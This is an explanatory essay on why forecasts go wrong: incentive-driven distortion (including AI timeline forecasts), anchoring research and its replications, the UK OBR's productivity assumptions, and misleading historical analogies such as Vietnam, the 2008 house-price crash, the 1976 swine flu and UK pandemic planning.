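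If established economists sincerely held more unusual views, their forecasts should have been more unusual in both surveys. The difference between the surveys suggests that some of them exaggerated to attract attention. But the surveys had different participants, and an economist may give an anonymous survey the same forecast she has already given her clients. Anonymity can also make people careless, because it removes the reward for being right.

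A stronger test would ask the same people the same question at the same time and randomly choose whose names to publish. Even that would detect only the distortions that forecasters know about, because a planner who has convinced herself that a low cost estimate is right will repeat it anonymously. Researchers can also check whether forecasts change when the rewards change, for example when a government gives an independent panel the job of forecasting growth.

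### AI developers, critics and safety advocates

AI developers, their critics and safety advocates all have reasons to distort their forecasts. Forecasts of fast progress help developers raise money and recruit staff. A critic known for doubting AI may lose followers by conceding that it has improved. Safety advocates may think that preparing too late would be much worse than preparing too early. If each year of late preparation does four times as much harm as each year of early preparation, an advocate whose beliefs centre on 2040 with a standard deviation of eight years would do best to publish a forecast of 2033.

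But she can be cautious without distorting her forecast. Hoga and Lehmann point out that people who want to avoid a risk can start from an unbiased estimate and still choose the safe course. The advocate could publish 2040 with a range and argue for being ready by 2033. This would also protect her credibility if 2033 passed uneventfully.

The timing of rewards favours forecasts of fast progress. Someone who predicts a breakthrough before 2035 could be proved right next month, but can't be proved wrong until 2035. A sceptic has to wait until then to be proved right. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch et al., 2017), which Hoga and Lehmann discuss, also describes how people scrutinise forecasts mainly after a disaster, so someone who always predicts disaster can look more skilful than a careful forecaster.

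Comparing a chief executive's public forecast with an anonymous survey of AI researchers can't show whether these incentives or sincere beliefs explain the difference, because the two groups contain different people with different information. People who expect fast progress are also more likely to join an AI company, so its staff might predict early dates even in an anonymous survey. Spending is some evidence of sincerity. Executives whose company borrows heavily to build data centres that will pay off only if progress is fast probably believe their own forecast, although they may be risking mostly other people's money. Critics and advocates can provide similar evidence by betting on their forecasts.

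Readers who suspect hype in a developer's or advocate's forecast cannot know how many years to add to the date unless they measure the distortion. A forecast can also err in the direction opposite to the forecaster's incentive. Benjamin Todd's public case for early dates gave him a reason to overestimate the speed of AI progress, but his forecasts were too slow.

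## How does a starting number pull an estimate?

The first number a forecaster considers can bias her estimate even when she has nothing to gain from the bias. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) called this effect anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of volunteers, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel land on 10 and 45% among those who saw it land on 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

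The anchoring index measures what fraction of the difference between two anchors appears in people's estimates. It is 0 if people ignore the anchor and 1 if they repeat it. Here the anchors differed by 55 points and the median estimates by 20, so the index is 20/55, or 0.36. It should have been 0, because the wheel gave no information about the United Nations.

An anchor can also be a past case, such as an earlier epidemic or AI's progress in recognising images, or it can come from the problem itself. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 when the list began with 1, and 2,250 when it began with 8. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from that result. A forecaster who calculates three years of compound growth and guesses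 the next twenty can underestimate in the same way.

People also seem to start from the chance of a single step when they estimate the chance that a series of steps will all succeed. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, most participants preferred a bet that required seven successful draws in a row, each with a 90% chance, to a bet with a 50% chance of winning. The chance of seven successes is 48%, so the mistake lowered their chance of winning by only two percentage points. But a plan with twenty such steps has only a 12% chance of working, and a planner who starts from 90% may still think it is likely to succeed.

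### Why do people stay close to the anchor?

Tversky and Kahneman attributed this pull to insufficient adjustment. Someone who starts at 65 moves down only until she reaches a number that seems plausible. If she finds anything between 25 and 45 plausible, she will stop at 45, but she would have stopped at 25 if she had started below that range. On this account, people with less time to adjust should stay closer to the anchor.

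Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, proposed that the comparison affects which evidence people recall. A person who considers whether the figure is above 65% may think of how many countries Africa has, and still have that in mind when she makes her estimate. Frederick and Mochon (2012) suggested instead that an anchor changes how people use the scale, without changing what they believe about the object. After someone has thought about a five-pound weight, 100 pounds sounds heavy, so she may give a suitcase a lower number without imagining it as lighter. If so, an anchor in different units should have no effect, and Frederick and Mochon found none. But Mussweiler (2001) found that a comparison could still affect estimates a week later, which is hard to explain by a brief change in how people use a scale.

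The evidence for selective recall has weakened. Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, supported it by showing that anchoring could disappear when the comparison brought to mind only what people would have thought of anyway. However, Harris and colleagues (2019) found no signs of selective recall in five experiments. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, tested the idea more directly by asking people for an example of the thing they had just compared with an anchor. The anchor did not bring matching examples to mind.

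The insufficient adjustment model has also failed a direct test. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues ran four studies with 898 people and found that giving them less time did not move their estimates closer to the anchor. In the two studies where people answered on a visual scale or chose between two options, anchoring disappeared. The researchers would discard this version of the model, but they still think some form of adjustment is the most promising explanation.

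*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study of 1,968 people, found that anchoring was stronger when people had a second task to do, and weaker when the anchor was less informative or people felt they knew more about the subject. These results fit adjustment, but they also fit a simpler explanation based on noise, in which people with only a vague estimate rely more on the number they are given. That could explain why distraction mattered and time pressure didn't, if distraction makes people's estimates vaguer and a short deadline doesn't. It also implies that anchors should affect speculative forecasts more than most, because the forecasters have little other information.

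### Which effects replicate?

The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 results and found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. The effect remained large after allowing for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If estimates follow a normal curve, a shift of that size puts about 80% of one group above the average of the other. But the effect varied greatly between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular setting. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, as in the well-known wheel-of-fortune experiment, when it measured something different from the estimate, and when people merely happened to see it.

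Incidental anchors, numbers that people merely happen to see, have done badly in replications. An early claim was that people would pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, a page in a database of replications, lists two attempts to repeat this kind of result, and both failed. In the larger, by Klein and colleagues (2018), the effect was 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.30 in the original, and was indistinguishable from zero. The other, *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?* (Shanks and colleagues, 2020), found no significant effect in three studies, although the standard comparison task still produced one. *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* (Onuki, Honda and Ueda, 2021) likewise found no effect in five experiments when people saw a number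 alone.

A modeller's estimate can therefore be pulled by numbers she has compared with the quantity she is forecasting, such as last year's figure, a colleague's estimate or her own first draft. An unrelated number in a headline is unlikely to influence her.

Anchors also affect prices less than early studies suggested. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021), in *Anchoring in economics*, combined 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for something and found a moderate effect. According to *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical*, the effect disappeared when people made real purchases. But the registered study of 1,968 people found that rewards for accuracy made little or no difference, so an anchor may still influence a forecaster with money at stake.

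### Do experts ignore anchors?

Northcraft and Neale (1987) tested estate agents and business students in Tucson, Arizona. Both groups toured a house for sale and received a packet of information about it. The packets differed only in the asking price, which ranged from about 12% below a professional valuation to about 12% above it. Kahneman later gave the anchoring index as 41% for the agents and 48% for the students, meaning that a $10,000 increase in the asking price raised the agents' valuations by about $4,100 and the students' by about $4,800. The agents denied that the asking price had influenced them.

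An anchor can also narrow the range of possibilities that experts explore. Engineers who estimate how much oil a field will produce can't see the rock between their wells, so they often build one base-case model and vary its inputs. JPT, an oil industry publication, warns that a base case can act as an anchor and lead engineers to underestimate uncertainty. Suppose the base case predicts 100 million barrels and assumes that the layers of sand containing the oil are connected. Varying both the sand's thickness and its oil content by 20% in either direction gives a range of 64 to 144 million. But if the layers are not connected and the wells reach only half the oil, the range is 32 to 72 million. An engineer who only adjusts the base case never considers anything below 64 million. JPT's warning is plausible, but it is a professional opinion and not a measurement of how often this happens.

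Tversky and Kahneman measured the pull of a starting number in ordinary estimates. One group gave a high or low value for each of 24 quantities, chosen so that the truth had only a 10% chance of lying beyond it. A second group saw the first group's median answers and gave the odds that the truth lay beyond them. If both groups had the same beliefs, the second should have given odds of 9 to 1 against, but its median was 3 to 1. The truth lay beyond the first group's values 24% of the time rather than the intended 10%, so that group was overconfident. The second group was slightly underconfident, giving an average probability of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time.

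Tversky and Kahneman argued that the first group started from a best guess and did not move far enough from it, while the second started from the value in the question or from even odds. Soll and Klayman later found that people were less overconfident when they gave a median as well as the two ends of a range, although thinking about the median should have strengthened the anchor. Anchoring on a best guess is therefore at most one reason why ranges are too narrow.

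### When is the pull justified?

A number that contains information should influence an estimate. Suppose a forecaster has an old value and some new evidence, both right on average, with independent errors whose variances are u and v. The most accurate combination gives the old value a weight of v/(u + v). For example, a past average might give a growth estimate of 2%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, while recent data give 1%, with a standard deviation of half a point. The old average should then get a weight of 0.25/1.25, or 20%, which makes the best forecast 1.2%. A forecaster who publishes 1.5% has given the old average a weight of 50%, so her bias is the extra 30 percentage points of weight.

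The anchoring index measures all the weight people give a starting number, including any that is justified, so a high index doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. People should have ignored the number on the wheel, so its entire effect was error. But they have reason to give an asking price some weight, because a seller may know about a leaking roof or a planned railway station. Northcraft and Neale had invented the asking prices, but the agents couldn't have known that. Part of the 41% may therefore have been reasonable, though the agents were wrong to think the price hadn't affected them.

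Lieder and colleagues (2018) argue that staying close to an anchor can also be rational, because adjusting an estimate takes time and at some point further accuracy isn't worth the effort. This is a good defence of someone guessing about the United Nations for a psychologist, but not of an official whose forecast will determine a national budget.

Campbell and Sharpe (2009), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices*, tested whether a record of forecasts gave too much weight to an anchor. Suppose m is the best forecast, A is the anchor, and w is the excess weight the forecaster gives the anchor, so that she publishes F = wA + (1 − w)m. On average, the outcome minus her forecast is then w/(1 − w) × (F − A). If w is zero, her errors are unrelated to the distance between her forecast and the anchor. If w is 20%, the average outcome will be farther from the anchor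 than her forecast is, by a quarter of that distance. For example, if the anchor is 2 and she forecasts 4, the average outcome will be 4.5.

Campbell and Sharpe tested whether consensus forecasts of monthly US economic figures from 1990 to 2006 were anchored to the previous months' figures. The forecasts were too close to those figures, and some of the resulting errors were large and predictable. Interest rates reacted only to the part of each error that this pattern didn't predict, which suggests that bond traders had already allowed for the pattern.

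A consensus can fail this test even if every forecaster is rational. Suppose last month's figure suggests 2, and each forecaster also has private evidence that is as reliable as that figure and has its own independent error. The private evidence averages 4. Each forecaster should give the two sources equal weight, so the consensus is 3. But averaging the private evidence across many forecasters largely cancels its errors, so the best forecast combining all the evidence is close to 4. Bordalo and colleagues (2020) found that individual economists in US surveys typically overreacted to news while the consensus underreacted. Campbell and Sharpe's result therefore shows that the consensus gave old figures too much weight, but not that the individual economists did.

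### Britain's missing productivity recovery

A past average can anchor forecasts for years. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the forecasts that the British government uses for its budgets, and one of its most important assumptions is how fast productivity, or output per hour worked, will grow. According to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025), productivity grew by an average of 2.1% a year from 1998 to 2007, before and at the start of the financial crisis, but by only 0.6% a year from 2010 to 2019 and 0.4% from 2020 to 2024.

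Over most of this period, the OBR forecast a recovery in productivity growth that didn't come. Prospect asked as early as 2016, in *Productivity growth*, whether the OBR was too optimistic, and the OBR later acknowledged in *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* that its successive forecasts had been too optimistic. In November 2017 it cut its assumed growth rate to 1.2%, but its 2018 long-term projections still had growth rising to 2.0% a year from 2030–31.

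*Trend setters* (Christensen and Thwaites, 2025) reports that the OBR justified its March 2025 assumption as roughly halfway between the averages for the decades before and after the crisis. In November 2025 the OBR cut the assumption again, from 1.3% to 1.0%. The table below shows the weight on the earlier decade that would produce each assumption if the OBR had simply taken a weighted average of 2.1% and 0.6%. The weights are only a rough guide, because the OBR considered much more than these two numbers and in 2017 didn't yet have the full second average.

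| OBR assumption | Productivity growth | Implied weight on the earlier decade |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017, five years ahead | 1.2% | 40% |
| 2018, from 2030–31 | 2.0% | 93% |
| March 2025, medium term | 1.3% | 47% |
| November 2025, medium term | 1.0% | 27% |

The right weight depends on whether the slowdown was temporary and how soon a temporary one would have ended. Suppose a forecaster in 2017 gave equal chances to a temporary and a permanent slowdown, and thought a temporary one had a 20% chance of ending each year. After eight years without a recovery, she should have put the chance that it was temporary at 14%. If she had instead assumed a 5% chance of ending each year, she could still have put that chance at 40%. But even a temporary slowdown would then have had only a 23% chance of ending within five years, so she shouldn't have expected a recovery within a five-year forecast.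 On either assumption, staying near the halfway point for eight years is hard to justify.

The OBR's best defence is that those eight years included a pandemic and an energy crisis, which made them a poor test of the underlying trend. It also says that earlier versions of the official data seemed to show productivity growth rising after the pandemic towards the rate it had assumed. But Christensen and Thwaites argue that long-standing trends had made a downgrade overdue, and that an old average deserves less weight the older it gets.

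Other economists thought that giving the old average too little weight was also a risk. City AM's *OBR risks being 'unreasonably pessimistic' as Reeves set to be given leeway* quotes two analysts at Pantheon Macroeconomics who objected to assuming that productivity would stay almost stagnant forever. They calculated from tax data that it had grown by 2.1% in the year to the second quarter of 2025. Christensen and Thwaites's estimate for the same period was 1.6%, but they warn against relying on any single year of such erratic data. Besides the weight it gives the old average, the new forecast includes 0.2 percentage points of growth from AI. Without that, it would be 0.8%, equivalent to a weight of only 13% on the earlier decade.

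The OBR appears to have put too much weight on an anchor, but all its misses come from one long slowdown in one country. Campbell and Sharpe could test many separate monthly figures, whereas the OBR's successive forecasts mostly repeated one mistaken expectation. An unbiased forecaster could have made the same mistake through bad luck. Either way, the productivity assumption has a large effect on the budget forecast. The OBR expects a surplus of £22 billion on the government's day-to-day budget in 2029–30. If productivity growth stayed at 0.5%, it would instead expect a deficit of £6 billion, and if growth rose to 1.5%, a surplus of £59 billion.

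### Finland's return to average growth

Finnish forecasters have made a similar assumption, according to *Tutkimusraportti* (2026), a press release from Kalevi Sorsa -säätiö, a social democratic think tank. Its researchers interviewed seven forecasting bodies, including the finance ministry, the central bank and two commercial banks, and found that the forecasts assume the economy will return to its average growth rate the next year or within a few years. For 2011 to 2025, the finance ministry's spring forecasts of the following year's growth averaged 1.7%, while actual growth averaged 0.7%.

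The think tank opposes tying spending cuts closely to such forecasts, so it has a reason to emphasise their failures. It criticises the forecasters for predicting growth every spring for all the years ahead, although the economy shrank in several of them. Like the recessions the IMF missed, this is weak evidence of bias. The average error of a full percentage point is better evidence, but Finland may simply have been unlucky in those fifteen years, which included the euro crisis, a pandemic and the loss of trade with Russia.

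The ministry's incentives probably don't explain the whole error, since all seven bodies made errors of similar size and mostly overestimated growth. They also shared poor data. The first official figure for the previous year's growth differed from the final one by an average of 0.7 points, so forecasters often didn't know how fast the economy had recently grown.

The think tank also reports that using the average growth of the previous ten years would have been slightly more accurate than the ministry's forecasts. This rule relies entirely on a past average, so expecting growth to return to its average may not have been the mistake in itself. But a ten-year average drops its oldest year with each update, and by the early 2020s it would no longer have included the fast growth from before the financial crisis.

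## Why do superficially similar historical cases mislead modellers?

The OBR took a growth rate from the past, but a forecaster who uses a historical analogy often also takes an explanation of what caused the earlier events, how fast they unfolded and what ended them. An official who decides that a new influenza virus is like the one of 1918 gets a death rate, a speed of spread and a deadline from a single comparison. If the resemblance is only superficial, all of these assumptions can be wrong at once.

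### Surface and structural similarity

Gentner (1983) argued in *Structure-Mapping* that an analogy rests on relations between things, not on their attributes. Plumbing is a good analogy for an electric circuit because pressure drives water through a pipe much as voltage drives current through a wire, even though a wire looks nothing like a pipe. Two historical cases are structurally similar if similar causes produce similar effects in both. They are superficially similar if they share features, such as a place or a type of person, that may have had nothing to do with the outcome.

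People often fail to notice a structural similarity even when they remember the earlier case well. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once. In one experiment, 27 students first memorised three stories, including one about a general who couldn't send his whole army down one road to a fortress because the roads were mined, so he sent small groups down many roads to arrive together.

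Of the 12 students who received a hint that one of the stories might help, 11 found the solution. Only 3 of the 15 without the hint solved it, and two of those gave incomplete answers and said they hadn't thought of using the stories. Both groups had recalled the general's story equally well. More students used the general's story unprompted when it was the only one to remember. Pedone (2001) summarises this line of research as showing success rates of about 10% with no story and 30% with a very different story, with roughly another 50% succeeding after a hint.

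Surface features may come to mind more easily because they need no analysis. Anyone can see at once that a problem involves a doctor and a tumour, but it takes some work to see that it involves a force too strong to send along one path. In a 1993 experiment by Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, new stories mostly reminded people of earlier ones with similar characters and objects, yet the same people judged stories with similar plots a better basis for inference. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, lists this reliance on surface features among the field's main generalisations, but notes that researchers later disputed them.

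The dispute is partly about whether laboratory puzzles resemble ordinary reasoning. *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) cites research in which people who composed analogies to support a political view typically chose structurally similar ones. Expertise also helps. Novick (1988) found that students with strong mathematics scores were more likely to use an earlier problem with the same structure, and quicker to abandon a misleading one. Surface similarity is also often a fair guide, because things that look alike often work alike.

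An analogy can also lead people to consider fewer alternatives. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, students given no story proposed an average of 2.12 solutions besides the correct one, while those who had read about the general proposed 1.17. The share who suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive fell from 28% to 2%. Students with a good answer had less reason to keep looking, so proposing fewer wasn't necessarily a mistake. But a modeller who stops looking after finding a bad analogy will miss the alternatives.

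Some students carried over a bad solution. When Gick and Holyoak asked them to solve the general's problem themselves, 24 of 45 suggested sending small groups down one road in succession. Ten of these 24 then proposed spreading the ray treatment over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. Soldiers who arrive in succession can gather at the fortress, but spreading out the treatment leaves the healthy tissue as exposed as the tumour. Gick and Holyoak asked for every idea, including rejected ones, so it's unclear how many students believed this would work.

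### Do irrelevant reminders change advice?

Thomas Gilovich tested whether irrelevant similarities to past events affect foreign policy advice in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). He gave 42 political science students a made-up crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a smaller one. Some students read a version with incidental reminders of the period before the Second World War, when Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia at the Munich conference of 1938. For example, refugees fled in boxcars, and officials held a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. The other version had refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the US secretary of state during much of the Vietnam War. The strategic situation was the same in both, but students who read the Second World War version recommended stronger intervention.

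In two related studies, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated hypothetical players more highly if the descriptions included irrelevant comparisons with current professionals. The result needs support from larger studies, because these samples are small and the comparisons resemble the incidental anchors whose effects later researchers couldn't replicate.

Ghilani and colleagues ran four larger experiments, with 1,282 people in total, on real events whose outcomes were still unknown. In two of them, some participants read that harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 had led to war, and others read that appeasement at Munich had. All then read that the United States had been either tough or conciliatory in nuclear negotiations with Iran, and forecast what Iran would do. If the historical lesson affected forecasts, people who had read about Munich should have expected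 worse results from a conciliatory policy, and people who had read about Versailles should have expected worse results from a tough one.

Across all four experiments, the average effect was 0.08 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Among people who knew relatively little about the current situation, it was 0.24. This fits the finding that anchors have more influence on people who feel they know less, but the evidence is fragile. The pattern first appeared in an unplanned analysis, and zero can't be ruled out if the true effect is allowed to differ between experiments. In one experiment, about military action against Islamic State, the text and the table of averages give opposite directions for the effect.

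A brief reminder of history seems to have little effect on a well-informed person's forecast, but officials and modellers may argue from the same analogy for months.

### The analogies behind the Vietnam War

Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, used interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to study the American decisions about Vietnam in 1965. He concluded that three analogies could account for those decisions: Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had defeated the French in 1954.

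The Korean War was the most influential analogy in American decisions about Vietnam. North Korea invaded the South in 1950, and an American-led force drove it back, but China entered the war as that force approached the Chinese border. If Vietnam was similar, the United States could save the South by putting pressure on the North, as long as it didn't provoke China. The analogy therefore favoured gradual bombing over withdrawal or an all-out attack, and President Lyndon Johnson chose gradual bombing.

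The comparison with Korea assumed that the war in South Vietnam depended on outside direction. American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) argues that major Communist powers had directed the Korean conflict, whereas the one in Vietnam had local roots. Bombing the North could do little about local causes. George Ball, a senior State Department official, recognised at the time that Vietnam differed from Korea. The differences he listed in an October 1964 memorandum included the South's weak government and the absence of a clear invasion.

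Vietnam then became an analogy itself. Jeffrey Record examines the problems caused by relying too heavily on Munich and Vietnam, perhaps the two most influential analogies in American policy since 1945. People usually cite Munich in favour of using force and Vietnam against it, so an adviser who chooses one can settle on a recommendation before studying the new crisis.

Leaders may also use an analogy to justify a decision they made for other reasons. Blair, Lendway and Schwartz surveyed 4,444 Americans in three experiments for *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (2024). When a president justified a policy with a historical analogy, approval of his strategy rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. Other reasoned justifications, such as expert assessments, were about as persuasive. A leader's speeches are therefore weak evidence of what persuaded the leader. The private records Khong studied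 are better evidence, although officials also try to win arguments in private.

Blair and colleagues also cite the historian Ernest May, who found that policymakers tend to use the first comparison that comes to mind without testing whether it applies. Examples from housing finance and public health show how such a comparison becomes a number and then a forecast.

### House prices before 2008

In *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (2008), Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues asked why investors hadn't foreseen the wave of defaults on subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records. They found that analysts understood a fall in house prices would cause heavy losses, but thought such a fall very unlikely. The table below gives August 2005 forecasts by analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers.

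| House prices | Probability | Loss on the loans |
|---|---|---|
| Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Growth slows to 5% by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

Weighting each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of 6.0%. In the worst scenario, which the analysts labelled a "meltdown", house prices fell by about 14% in total. They actually fell by about 27% nationally between 2006 and 2012.

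Recent American history supported the view that a national fall in house prices was unlikely. Prices had dropped sharply in Texas after oil prices collapsed in the 1980s, and in New England and California in the early 1990s, but the country as a whole had avoided a large fall since the Depression. Analysts at one bank considered a national decline a remote risk, and noted that annual price growth hadn't been negative since at least 1992. In 2005, prices had again risen much faster in some regions than in others, so more local falls seemed the natural risk to worry about. Investors could protect themselves against local falls by holding loans from many regions.

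The causes were different this time. An oil price collapse hurts places that produce oil, whereas easy credit had raised demand for houses in many states, and lenders could withdraw that credit from all of them at once. Rising prices had also let borrowers in difficulty sell their homes or refinance. When prices stopped rising, more of them defaulted, lenders became more cautious and prices fell further.

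Modellers wrongly assumed that house prices in different regions would move largely independently. Suppose an investor spreads loans equally over 20 regions with equally variable house prices. If price changes in any two regions have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the average price change is 62% lower than for a single region, but at a correlation of 0.7 it is only 15% lower.

The error looks more obvious now than it did then, because people overestimate how predictable events were once they know the outcome. Forecasters in 2005 could have cited Australia and Britain, where house price booms had recently levelled off without a crash, or Japan, Finland and Sweden, where property prices had collapsed in the early 1990s. Most detailed data on subprime loans covered only years of rising prices, although property records in Massachusetts included the earlier regional crash. The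 evidence justified giving a national fall in prices more than a 5% chance, though it didn't justify certainty.

### Swine influenza in 1976

In early 1976, an influenza virus related to one found in pigs infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. Scientists had linked this family of viruses to the 1918 pandemic because of antibodies found in older people. The soldier who died was young, like many of the victims in 1918, and the earlier pandemic had also spread through army camps.

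David Mathews, the US health secretary, wrote in a memorandum that influenza had killed half a million Americans in 1918 and was projected to kill a million in 1976. The population had roughly doubled since 1918, so the new figure looks like the old one scaled up. That calculation assumes the virus would spread and kill as influenza had in 1918.

Other pandemics suggested far fewer deaths. Influenza killed about 70,000 Americans in 1957 and 34,000 in 1968, according to common estimates. Adjusting for population growth gives about 90,000 and 37,000 deaths for 1976. The choice of year therefore changed the forecast by a factor of 11 to 27, even if a pandemic was certain.

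Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) report in *The Swine Flu Affair* that members of the government's advisory panel would have put the chance of a swine flu pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody asked them for a number. If a pandemic would have killed a million people, the expected toll was between 20,000 and 200,000.

In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population. Vaccinations began in October and reached more than 40 million people, but no pandemic came. The government stopped the programme in December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that the vaccine seems to have caused in about one in every 100,000 people vaccinated.

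The most important difference was that the virus had spread among recruits in crowded barracks but didn't establish itself outside the base. Its severity was also in doubt, because antibodies can show that two viruses are related but not that the new one is as deadly as the old one. Bacterial pneumonia had caused many of the deaths in 1918, and by 1976 doctors had antibiotics for it.

Officials had good reason to act quickly, because vaccine had arrived too late to prevent most of the damage in 1957 and 1968, and manufacturers needed months to make it. These precedents supported producing the vaccine in the spring, but they didn't show that people should receive it before the virus had appeared anywhere else. Some scientists wanted to store it until then. The fact that no pandemic came doesn't prove the plan was wrong, since an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. Officials erred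 by planning as if one severe precedent were the forecast.

### Britain's influenza plan

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, published in July 2024, that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was about influenza. The inquiry criticised it for concentrating on the effects of an epidemic and giving too little attention to preventing its spread.

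Past cases shaped the estimates in the UK government's 2017 public risk register. The register gave a range of 20,000 to 750,000 deaths for an influenza pandemic, but only up to 100 for an outbreak of a new infectious disease. The larger range is consistent with the influenza pandemics of the past century. The smaller figure resembles the record of SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed fewer than 800 people worldwide in 2003 and none in the UK. COVID-19, caused by another coronavirus, had killed more than 200,000 people in the UK by 2023.

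Planners had influenza as a model for a disease that spread everywhere and SARS as a model for one that hospitals could contain. COVID-19 was in the same biological family as SARS, but like influenza it spread globally and before symptoms appeared. People with SARS mostly passed it on after they had become seriously ill, so isolating patients could stop it. The assumption that a new coronavirus outbreak would be small failed because people could spread COVID-19 while they still felt well.

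The influenza plan also assumed that nobody could stop a pandemic virus from spreading, partly because influenza spreads so quickly. The average interval between one influenza infection and the next is about three days, so if health workers find a contact four days after she became infected, she has probably already passed it on. For the early strains of COVID-19 the interval was five or six days, so quarantining her on the fourth day could still prevent more than half of the infections she would have caused.

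Giving influenza priority was reasonable, because it had caused four pandemics since 1918 and no coronavirus was known to have caused one. But two dangerous coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had emerged since 2002, and a MERS outbreak in South Korea in 2015 had infected 186 people. The following year, English health officials held a MERS outbreak exercise that considered contact tracing and quarantine.

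South Korea expanded its testing and tracing after 2015 and recorded fewer than 1,000 deaths from COVID-19 in 2020. Its planners had also learned from one recent case, which happened to be more useful than the influenza pandemics. Their success doesn't show that they reasoned better about analogies in general, and the two countries differed in many other ways.

### When people wrongly dismiss a precedent

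People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a valid comparison. In *This Time Is Different* (2009), the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff examined financial crises in 66 countries over eight centuries. They describe how, before crises, people repeatedly believed that the old rules no longer applied because people had become wiser, institutions had improved or technology had changed the economy.

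Early in 2008, before the worst of the financial crisis, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff compared the United States with 18 earlier banking crises in rich countries and found similar warning signs, including a large rise in house prices and heavy foreign borrowing. A later comparison found that house prices had fallen by an average of 35% after inflation over the six years following severe banking crises. American house prices fell 27% between 2006 and 2012, or about 35% after inflation. The close match is partly luck, because individual countries had varied widely around the average. The average was still much more accurate than the forecast of analysts who relied on recent American data.

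A history of crises can't show how often a boom ends in one, because it leaves out the booms that ended quietly. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues (2012), economists at the International Monetary Fund, studied credit booms whether or not they ended in a crisis, and found that about one in three led to a banking crisis. A forecaster who predicted no crisis during every boom would therefore have been right about two times in three.

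If Lehman's analysts had given their meltdown scenario even a one-in-three chance and reduced the other probabilities in proportion, their forecast of expected mortgage losses would have risen from 6.0% to 9.3%. The effect on safer-looking investments would have been larger. For a bond that lost money only if losses on the loans exceeded 12%, the chance of a loss would have risen from 5% to 33%. The calculation is only a rough guide to how much a wrongly dismissed precedent can matter, because a banking crisis isn't the same event as a national fall in house prices.

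Reinhart and Rogoff's work doesn't imply that old patterns always return. British productivity growth, for example, didn't return to its old rate, and forecasters who expected it to were wrong for years. Anyone who claims that this time is different should identify which cause has changed and why that would alter the outcome. "Banks now spread their risks better" is such a claim, and an analyst could have tested it by asking what would happen if prices fell in every region.

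### How to test an analogy

Neustadt and May (1986), in *Thinking in Time*, recommend writing down the similarities and differences between a past case and the present one before drawing a lesson. They also recommend separating what is known about the present from what is unclear and what people presume. These steps make it harder to rely on the first case that comes to mind, but a long list of similarities can still mislead.

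A similarity to past cases is evidence for a predicted outcome only if it is more common in cases that had that outcome than in cases that didn't. Suppose a new virus has a 5% chance of causing a pandemic, and it shares a feature with 80% of the viruses that caused one and 40% of those that didn't. The feature doubles the odds, which raises the chance to 9.5%. If only 8% of the viruses that didn't cause a pandemic had the feature, the chance would rise to about 34%. Three independent features that each doubled the odds would raise it to 30%, but if all three had the same cause, the second and third might add little. At Fort Dix, a soldier's youth and the crowded barracks were not independent signs of a pandemic like the one in 1918, because most people on an army base are young and live close together.

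The next step is to name the mechanism that would make the present case turn out like the past one. An example is that patients become infectious only after they are ill enough to go to hospital, rather than just that both diseases are caused by coronaviruses. Doctors can look for this delay in infectiousness in the first few dozen cases.

A modeller should then look for cases with a different outcome and check whether the mechanism was absent. Respiratory viruses provide several examples. The table below uses approximate average intervals between one person's infection or symptoms and those of the person they infect.

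| Outbreak | Interval between cases | When people mostly spread it | Did authorities contain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2003 | 8 days | After serious symptoms | Yes |
| Influenza, 2009 | 3 days | Around the start of symptoms | No |
| MERS in South Korea, 2015 | 12 to 13 days | After symptoms, mainly in hospitals | Yes |
| COVID-19, 2020 | 5 to 6 days | Often before symptoms | In a few countries, for a time |

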